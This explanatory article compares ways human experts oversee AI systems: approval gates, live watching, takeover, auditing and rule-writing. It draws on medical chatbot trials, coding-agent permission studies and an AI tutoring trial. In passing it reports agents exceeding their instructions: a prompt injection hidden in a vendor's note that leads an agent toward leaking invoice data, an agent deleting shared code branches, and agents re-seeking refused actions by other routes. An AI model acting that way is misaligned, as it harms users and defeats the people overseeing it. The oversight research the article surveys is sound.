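# Roles for human experts in overseeing AI, beyond approving its actions

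## What approval gates are and what else experts can do

An approval gate is a point at which an AI system stops until a person accepts or rejects the output or action it proposes. In professional fields that person is often a domain expert, someone who knows enough to judge the work itself, such as a physician for medical advice, a teacher for an explanation to a pupil, or an engineer for a change to software. Approval is the most familiar role for experts, but there are others. A physician can plan the work with the AI, watch it as it works, take over the hard cases, decide first and have the AI check her decision, correct mistakes after delivery, audit a sample of finished cases, or write the rules under which the AI operates. These roles differ in which mistakes they catch, how much expert time they take, and who is answerable when something goes wrong.

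### One patient's question

Suppose a man writes to his clinic that he has had a cough for three weeks, and asks what it is and what he should do. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for requests like his, tested on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. The system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews the patient by text until it has enough information for a list of likely diagnoses and a treatment plan, then ends the conversation without revealing either. It then writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both alongside the full transcript and edits them as she sees fit. The patient gets no diagnosis until she authorises the message or follows up with the patient herself.

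That is an approval gate, and a fairly broad one, since the physician can rewrite the answer as well as accept or refuse it. The design also includes a rule that g-AMIE may not give individualised medical advice during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, and a separate AI component checks every reply against the rule. A doctor who writes a rule like this affects every conversation, including those she will never read.

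A physician can also watch the AI's conversations live and interrupt if necessary. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE chat with 100 real patients of a Boston primary care practice before their urgent care appointments. This time AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms and for discussion with their clinician, and no doctor approved its replies first. A physician followed each chat on a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the patient showed marked emotional distress over the chat, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat.

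Right afterwards, the same physician spoke with the patient and corrected the AI's mistakes. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which gives a slightly lower number of patients, reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. There were no safety stops. The threshold for stopping a chat was high, so anyone who judged the chatbot only by its stops would have missed its ordinary mistakes.

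Either the expert or the AI can initiate a takeover. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional software, distinguishes the two cases. In the first, an expert monitors the agent, takes control when she sees a critical error or an irreversible step, and then hands control back. In the second, the agent asks for help, giving its reason and the exact action it needs. With the coughing patient, the doctor might interrupt the chat because the patient has mentioned blood, or the AI might refer him to her because it cannot tell how urgent his case is.

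A version of that second handover already exists in Utah, where Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI agent handles prescription renewals. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to renew a normally eligible prescription there. The system turned the request down and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video.

The Utah pilot also moves expert review from before the decision to after it. According to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients, licensed reviewers check every decision after the AI has made it. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the first threshold as 250 patients, but Axios gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean far more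 reviewing.

In an audit by sample, the expert looks back at only a selected share of decisions rather than all of them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from teaching, a study of eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each week the tutors read anonymised chat logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations. The course team used that feedback to update the assistant only once during the study, so a student who had received a bad explanation in week two did not benefit when a tutor spotted it.

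The two remaining jobs would change the order of events in the cough case. Before the interview, the doctor could agree with the AI on which causes it must rule out and what it must ask to do so. Or she could read the transcript and write down her own diagnosis before opening the AI's list to see whether it included something she had missed. g-AMIE's interface instead shows the physician the AI's assessment as soon as she opens the case.

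### User, agent, expert, overseer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an AI agent as a software system that is built around one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. A chatbot that interviews a patient over many turns, writes a note and drafts a message to be sent clearly fits this description, while one that only answers questions barely does.

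The user is the person the system serves. Feng and colleagues define the user slightly differently, as whoever issues the initial request, and they sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their scale suits software developers, who can usually read the changes they approve, but it is a poor fit for the man with the cough, because his approval of a diagnosis would be no evidence that it was right. The description therefore needs to include the domain expert separately from the user.

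*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the party that delegates authority to an agent, the operator who approves or monitors on that party's behalf, and the people whom the results affect. Institutions can divide these roles, as when a clinic delegates authority to an AI, a doctor operates it, and the results affect a patient. The results can also affect people who never used the system, such as a relative whom the patient infects because the AI missed tuberculosis.

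Overseer is the narrowest of these terms. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve it for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, is able to do so consciously, and can intervene to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that somebody must assign the task, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is useful but not an overseer. Overseers don't need to be domain experts. For example, a hospital compliance officer who can't read a scan may oversee an AI system through complaint reports.

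One person often holds two of these roles. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and step in. They stress that the layers contain roles, not individuals. In their example, an AI tool flags bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads scans with its help belongs to the task layer as its user, but she is overseeing when she overrides a false alarm and reports that such alarms keep happening. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses works only in the oversight layer.

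Baum and Laux note that an overseer who also takes part in the work knows it well but may lose critical distance from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation and using displays that show when the person's judgement differs from an outside benchmark. The Boston study was designed so that the physician who supervised a patient's chat was never the clinician who later saw that patient.

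### In the loop and on the loop

People in computing and law have long described human involvement as being "in the loop" or "on the loop." A person in the loop contributes to each result, and nothing happens without her. A person on the loop can step in, but the system otherwise runs by itself. The terms are easy to grasp but so loose that writers have applied "in the loop" both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program.

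Baum and Laux instead use a causal test of whether the process can still produce an output without the person. If it cannot, her contribution is constitutive and she is in the loop, which they compare to a gate. If the process produces outputs by default but she can prevent, change or override them, her contribution is corrective and she is on the loop, which they compare to a switch.

The difference can be hard to see on screen. Suppose doctors at two clinics review an AI's draft replies to patients with a cough. At the first clinic, the reply is sent only when the doctor presses "approve". At the second, it is sent after ten minutes unless she presses "stop". She may read with equal care in either clinic. But if an emergency calls her away before she reads the draft, the first clinic's patient waits for an answer, while the second clinic's patient receives a message that no doctor has read.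 A scale of automation published by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000 treats these arrangements as neighbouring steps, whereas Baum and Laux consider them different in kind.

Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A synchronous overseer can act before an output takes effect, as the Boston physicians could by interrupting a chat. An asynchronous overseer acts later and changes how the system will behave in future, as the statistics tutors did. An anticipatory overseer sets limits in advance, but Baum and Laux add that this person must be able to observe how the live system behaves and revise the limits. A doctor who writes a rule and can never revisit it has only helped to design the system.

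These terms don't always match the names developers give their own products. Vedadi and colleagues say g-AMIE works under "asynchronous oversight", since the physician may open the case long after the interview ended. But the advice cannot reach the patient without her authorisation, so she is a gate by the causal test. She is in the loop for the delivery of the advice but not for the interview, which runs and ends without her.

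Baum and Laux conclude from this that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so as a formality, is fully in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight. Faas and colleagues, summarising the argument, write that a gate which people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". The argument also rests partly on a definition. Baum and Laux always use "oversight" to mean a corrective position, so they count even a careful approver, in that role, as a working part of the process. She may also be an overseer, but then she holds two roles.

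The obvious objection is that approval gates prevent harm. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made it in a letter about the Doctronic pilot: "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization." The board wrote that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years, and it asked the state to suspend the programme at once. The state's own account partly supports the objection. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also mentioned disagreements between the AI and the supervising clinicians, with risk ratings from none to minor-to-moderate. Each disagreement gave a clinician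 the chance to overrule the software before the patient got the drug. Although the stakes were modest, the disagreements suggest that at least some clinicians were not signing everything as a formality.

Another advantage of a gate follows from the causal test. The action does not happen unless someone reviews it, which is very useful when a step is irreversible. As Zhu and Cai observe, an agent that asks for permission after doing something irreversible is only notifying the person. But waiting can also do harm, for instance to a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while a renewal sits in a queue.

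The objection shows that gates have some value, but it doesn't support the more common belief that having a gate means somebody is overseeing the system. What a gate stops depends on how well the approver reads the requests. When nearly every request is harmless, approvers pay less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. How many errors a careful approver catches is a factual question, whereas whether to call her an overseer is mostly a question of vocabulary.

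### Four yardsticks

Counting caught errors is one of four ways to compare an expert's possible jobs. The broadest is the quality of oversight as a whole, which Gaube and colleagues judge by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. At the next, people detect its errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, synergy, people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone so reliably that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

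All three levels require that the expert can see, notice and interpret the relevant information, and that she has the authority and practical means to act on it. Different jobs fail at different steps in this process. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail, and that an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the cough case, a doctor who approved only the interview plan could not know that the AI later recorded the wrong allergy. A doctor who watched the whole chat would have the wrong entry in front of her but could miss it among the many correct ones.

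That example contains both parts of the second yardstick, error detection. Coverage is the share of all errors that are in the cases the expert sees. The detection rate is the share of those errors that she catches. An expert can do well on one and badly on the other, and a report that "a doctor reviewed every case" gives only the coverage.

Throughput, the third measure, is the number of cases completed in a given time, or per hour of expert work. Raising it tends to lower detection, because slower reading tends to find more. Vedadi and colleagues found that physicians spent less time overseeing g-AMIE than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations. They compared separate studies, with actors as patients, so it is uncertain how much time would be saved in a real clinic.

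The fourth is accountability, meaning who answers for a mistake and whether that person could have prevented it. In the g-AMIE design, the physician remains responsible for the clinical decision, and she has some means of meeting that responsibility because she has the transcript, can make edits and can follow up with the patient herself. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. More overseers do not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system as a test case, they found that having two designated overseers risked spreading responsibility between them.

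### Counting the errors that remain

Error detection and throughput lend themselves to simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of cases, e the share of them that the AI gets wrong, c the coverage and d the detection rate. The AI makes N × e errors. A share c of those errors comes before the expert, and she catches a share d of what comes before her, so the share of all errors that she catches is c × d. What is left is

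**errors remaining = N × e × (1 − c × d)**

and the cost is

**expert time = cases reviewed × minutes each**

In an invented example, an AI drafts answers to 1,000 patients and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 answers. A doctor reviews every draft, so c is 1, and catches 30% of the errors, so d is 0.3. The number of errors left is 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 1 × 0.3) = 14. At two minutes per draft, she spends 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to catch six errors, which is roughly five and a half hours per error.

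More coverage would not help in this example, since the doctor already reviews every case. If she raised her detection rate to 60%, 8 errors would remain. If better rules or planning halved the AI's error rate to 1% and she reviewed exactly as before, 7 would remain. These numbers are made up and either improvement may be hard to get, so the comparison does not show that better rules work better than careful reading. But it does show that an expert can reduce the remaining errors by reviewing more cases, detecting more of the errors in them, or helping the AI make fewer errors. An approval gate on every case only increases the number of cases reviewed.

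Coverage is the share of errors the doctor sees, not the share of cases she reads, and the two can differ when she doesn't read every draft. If she reads 100 of the 1,000 drafts at random, she will see about a tenth of the errors. If something directs her to the doubtful drafts instead, the 100 she reads might contain half of the errors, for the same 200 minutes of work.

The formula assumes that the doctor fixes every error she catches and never spoils a correct answer, but Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. It also gives a missed pneumonia the same weight as a wrong clinic telephone number. Finally, it treats d as fixed, but in practice d will vary with the doctor's workload, what is on her screen, and how often the AI is wrong.

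Timing is missing from it too. An error that she catches before the message leaves never reaches the patient. One that she catches a week later has already reached him, and she can only repair what is still repairable. Sorted by the moment at which she acts, the doctor's possible roles in the cough case look like this:

| When the doctor acts | Role | What she does | In or on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
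| Before the interview | Writing rules | Forbids the AI to give a diagnosis during the chat | On, if she can revise the rule later |
| Before the interview | Planning | Agrees which causes the AI must rule out | In, if the AI cannot start without her |
| During the interview | Watching | Follows the chat and can interrupt it | On |
| During the interview | Taking over | Steps in and questions the patient herself | On, until she steps in |
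| Before the answer goes out | Taking hard cases | Answers the patients whom the AI passes to her | In, for those cases only |
| Before the answer goes out | Deciding first | Writes her own diagnosis, then compares the AI's | In |
| Before the answer goes out | Approving | Accepts, edits or rejects the draft | In |
| After the answer | Correcting | Contacts the patient and puts a mistake right | On |
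| After the answer | Auditing | Reads a selected share of finished cases | On |

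## What approval gates catch and miss

The doctor in the invented example caught 30% of the errors she was shown. Researchers have measured detection rates from about 14% to about 76% at approval gates. The reviewer's skill seems to explain only part of that range. Detection also depends on how many requests she has already answered, how rare harmful requests are, and how much of the harm is visible on her screen.

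### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Most of the direct measurements come from software, where the person approving actions is usually the user. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits a developer's files and runs commands on her computer. Until August 2026, it waited by default for her approval before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts and that approval fatigue set in.

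Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second AI model to approve actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, blocks the action if it seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and otherwise lets it run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this automated check with human approvers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

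The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked it in 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because even early in a session testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

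There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to other gates. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who suspects she is in a sandbox may approve a deletion she would block on her employer's database. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, just as it made that product the default, and its check is meant to block clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of testers behind the decline from 17% to 5%, and people who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

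Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and all came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

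The automated check also seems to perform worse on harder cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August article still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

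### Commands and plans

Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for a single permission.

A rejection rate doesn't measure how many problems reviewers catch, so the figures don't show that people catch thirteen times as many when they review plans. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and someone who rejected 3% would be refusing a lot of harmless ones. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another method, or because reading it made her realise she had asked for the wrong thing. Nobody has planted errors in Claude Code plans and counted how many of them users find.

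The contrast does show that these users often push back when the question is whether the agent has understood what they want, rather than approving whatever it proposes. This fits a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% that it had changed more than they had requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This may be because developers meet fewer risky commands than misunderstandings, but misunderstandings are also much easier for them to recognise.

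The survey also shows that careful habits in one kind of review carry over little to another. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, but everyone in it works with code, and many have the expertise one would want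 in a person approving a software agent's actions.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

### What the approver can see

A prompt that shows only a command leaves the approver to work out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let all actions run without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt didn't show how the command would affect the files. One such prompt was for "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains.

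*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval designs and found that previews of file changes and summaries of plans provide the richest information. But most prompts in commercial products are for single commands, and they show the raw command on one line.

An approval request can be clear and still not reveal the problem. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending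 the file would break the user's original instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show those earlier steps. They gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth design combined the facts from the log into one statement of what the action would do, and people who saw it approved 24.2%. The improvement came mostly from giving people more information. The gain from organising it better was small enough to be due to chance.

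The improvement came with slower decisions. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fourth design, about twice as long as with the bare prompt. Closer scrutiny also led people to refuse more harmless requests, and their approval rate for these fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Even the bare prompt in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers. So did the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), none of whom worked in software. In one arm of that study, 34 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce their travels publicly, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. It is debatable whether approving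 the phone call was an error, since the user may be glad of the help.

These rates are probably higher partly because bad requests were common. Participants who see one every second or third time have reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one among many ordinary prompts. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect. But if it is real, experiments with many planted errors will overstate the share of bad requests that approval gates catch in daily use, where most requests are harmless.

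### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Professionals can miss AI errors even in their own field. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. Still, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

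| Study | Who approved | Faulty requests or drafts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | about 25–35% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

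The physicians did worse than volunteers judging office tasks. This is little evidence about physicians' ability, since a subtle medical error is much harder to spot than an unwanted public post, but it shows that professional knowledge doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

Automation bias is a more convincing explanation here than fatigue, because 18 messages are not many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Unlike a tired approver, who doesn't really read the request, a biased one may read it carefully and still give the machine's answer too much weight, even on the first case of the morning.

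The review's main evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even these readers got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures describe how people respond to what they believe is AI advice and may not hold for any particular product.

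*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without any. Telling doctors to ignore the AI therefore can't solve automation bias, because they would lose the benefit of correct advice. According to the same review, people defer more when an answer is difficult to check for themselves. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

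### What the physicians' edits did to g-AMIE's diagnoses

Catching planted errors is a narrow test of an expert, because a physician who can rewrite the AI's advice might also improve it in ways the test wouldn't measure. The g-AMIE study is the best source of evidence on this, because Vedadi and colleagues had independent physicians rate each case before and after the overseeing physician's edits. The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. They also reviewed cases in which human clinicians had done the interview and the drafting, and they didn't know which cases were the AI's.

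The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's work improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 simulated scenarios (6.7%), worsened it in 13 (21.7%) and left it about as good as before in the other 43. They improved the diagnosis more often when they edited other clinicians' work, in 20% of the cases prepared by early-career physicians and about 17% of those prepared by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

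Part of the difference is that g-AMIE left less to improve, since its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians. When a draft is already good, changes are more likely to make it worse, some of them by chance. The reviewers were also using an unfamiliar tool without specific training. Many of their edits served purposes other than diagnosis, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes, adding warnings about when to seek urgent care, and adapting the text for billing or for other clinicians. The edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up and worsen the choice of tests.

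It is also possible that some of the raters were wrong and the reviewers right. The raters thought that the message to the patient had not been edited appropriately in 43.3% of cases, but experienced doctors often disagree about such edits. The study shows that an authorising physician doesn't automatically add diagnostic accuracy and that her changes can introduce errors, but it doesn't show that the physicians' review was useless.

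The physicians were better at removing details the AI had made up. Vedadi and colleagues found invented or misremembered details in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, about as often as in the human clinicians' notes. They report that reviewers consistently corrected these errors. The full transcript was on the same screen, so a reviewer who doubted a claim could check it against what the patient had said.

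Omissions are harder to repair at an approval gate. Each scenario came with ten warning signs worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians. No doctor would be expected to ask about all ten. But if the AI never asked the man with the cough about weight loss, the reviewing physician can't find his answer by reading carefully. The physician could send the message or request a follow-up consultation, and several physicians said in interviews that they wanted more options, such as calling the patient directly.

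### Time saved and time spent

Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Whether a gate saves time in a working clinic depends largely on the drafts. The physicians found g-AMIE's long notes mentally demanding to edit, though every case they reviewed did need an answer.

Clinics that let AI draft replies to patients' messages have often seen less benefit. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had extra text to read for messages they would not have answered anyway. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other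 live pilots also used few of the drafts, edited nearly every draft they sent, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

In a larger analysis released in July 2026, researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between primary care physicians and their patients (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026) and in some cases could add editing work instead of saving it.

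The heavy editing in live pilots is compatible with the experiment by Biro and colleagues, even though physicians in that experiment sent many faulty drafts unedited. Clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and most did. An edited draft may also still contain its error, for example if the physician changed the tone but missed a wrong dose.

### Tutors approving an AI tutor's messages

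A classroom trial gives a more favourable picture of an expert gate. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained further for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform showed either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages alone. In the others, LearnLM drafted each message, and one of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. Tutors had to revise each message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

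Pupils did at least as well with the supervised AI as with a human tutor. After a chat with supervised LearnLM, 93.0% corrected their mistake at the next attempt, compared with 91.2% after a human tutor and 65.4% after a written hint. On the first question of the following topic, 66.2% succeeded after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. On that question, supervised LearnLM could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse than human tutors to 12.4 points better.

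The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they did edit, the most common reason was the pace of the conversation (44.3% of edits). LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on, and tutors could tell when a child was about to give up. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone. These edits are a valuable contribution that a count of factual errors would not include.

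The trial is much less informative about how many errors the gate let through. After it ended, tutors searched the 926 drafts that tutors had edited and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. The search left out the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so any errors in those reached pupils without being counted, and the detection rate is unknown. The size of an edit also doesn't show how important it was. Most single-character changes removed an emoji, but one corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3.

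The study also had no group of pupils who used LearnLM without a tutor, so it is impossible to tell how much the tutors' approval contributed to the good results. The g-AMIE study could at least compare the drafts before and after review.

The gain in throughput was modest. After the trial, the LearnLM Team and Eedi ran a small simulation with six tutors and six colleagues playing pupils. Supervised sessions took longer than ordinary ones, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, but tutors could run 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. That works out at about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, a gain of 16%. When a person must read every message, her reading speed limits throughput, however fast the AI writes.

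### When a gate is worth its cost

Approval gates are burdensome, but some decisions justify the burden, so this evidence doesn't make a good case for abolishing them. Even the company with the most striking evidence against gates tells its customers to keep approving high-stakes production changes by hand.

Its cost per success is easy to estimate. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate, and t the time that each decision takes. Then

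**approver's time per harmful request caught = t ÷ (q × d)**

Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvers shown the bare prompt took about 16 seconds per request and caught 45% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, an approver would spend about ten hours reviewing requests for each harmful one she caught. With the fullest prompt she would catch more of them, but would spend about twelve hours per catch. The real times would probably be longer, because half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and attention would probably drop if nearly all were harmless.

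Ten hours is worth spending to prevent the loss of a company's customer records, but not the loss of a file that she could restore in a minute. This is one reason irreversible actions are the best candidates for a gate. The other is that they can't be corrected afterwards. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to agree, since 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people know which requests deserve their attention. The same study notes that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing once may not be enough. An approver who turns down a deletion may soon be asked to approve it in a different form.

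Letting harmless requests through without a prompt also reduces the reviewing time needed to catch each harmful one. If one in twenty of the remaining requests is harmful, that time falls from ten hours to about twelve minutes in the example. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that takes this approach. Its agents can freely read logs, look up documentation and edit files in the user's own project directories. They need the user's approval to write anywhere else in her home directory or to submit a computing job. The rule on writing exists because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its permissions. The weak point of any such scheme is the sorting, since a harmful action wrongly listed as harmless goes through without approval.

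An approver who receives fewer requests has time to read the fuller evidence that raised detection in the experiments. A physician who authorises ten treatment plans a day can read the transcripts, but one who authorises three hundred will probably read only the summaries, and before long only their first lines. Years of approving plans this way might also weaken her own diagnostic skill.

The last argument for gates is about authority, and better automated checks weaken it less than one might think. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its check had let through, it found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one incident from the company's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server.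 The user may have wanted that, or may have wanted to delete only the copies on his own machine. Only he knows which, and he could answer in a few seconds.

The question of authority is different for a patient, because he can't judge the advice and the AI has no licence to give it. The physician's approval in g-AMIE's design, like the physicians' review of the first prescription renewals in Utah, means that someone entitled to make the decision has made it. This is true even in the 43 scenarios where the physician's edits left the diagnosis no better or worse. But the approval is valuable to the patient only if the physician had time to read his case and a real option to say no.

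## Planning with an agent, watching it and taking over

A physician opens a g-AMIE case after the interview is over, so she can't ask a question that the AI left out. An expert who joins a task earlier can fill such gaps by agreeing on a plan with the agent before it starts, carrying out some of the steps herself, or following its work and interrupting.

In joint planning, the person and the agent agree on a list of steps, which the person can rewrite. With the coughing patient, a doctor might add tuberculosis to the causes the AI must rule out. In divided execution, the person does some of the steps and the agent does the rest. For instance, the AI might take the history while the doctor asks about the blood the patient has mentioned. In live watching, the agent does all the work unless the person steps in.

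Planning with an agent, watching it and taking over all differ from approving its actions. A planner can add something the agent never proposed, rather than only judging its proposals. Someone who does some of the steps produces part of the result herself. A watcher can leave without stopping the work, so she is on the loop rather than in it. Real products combine these roles with approval gates, for example by making the agent wait until the person accepts the finished plan.

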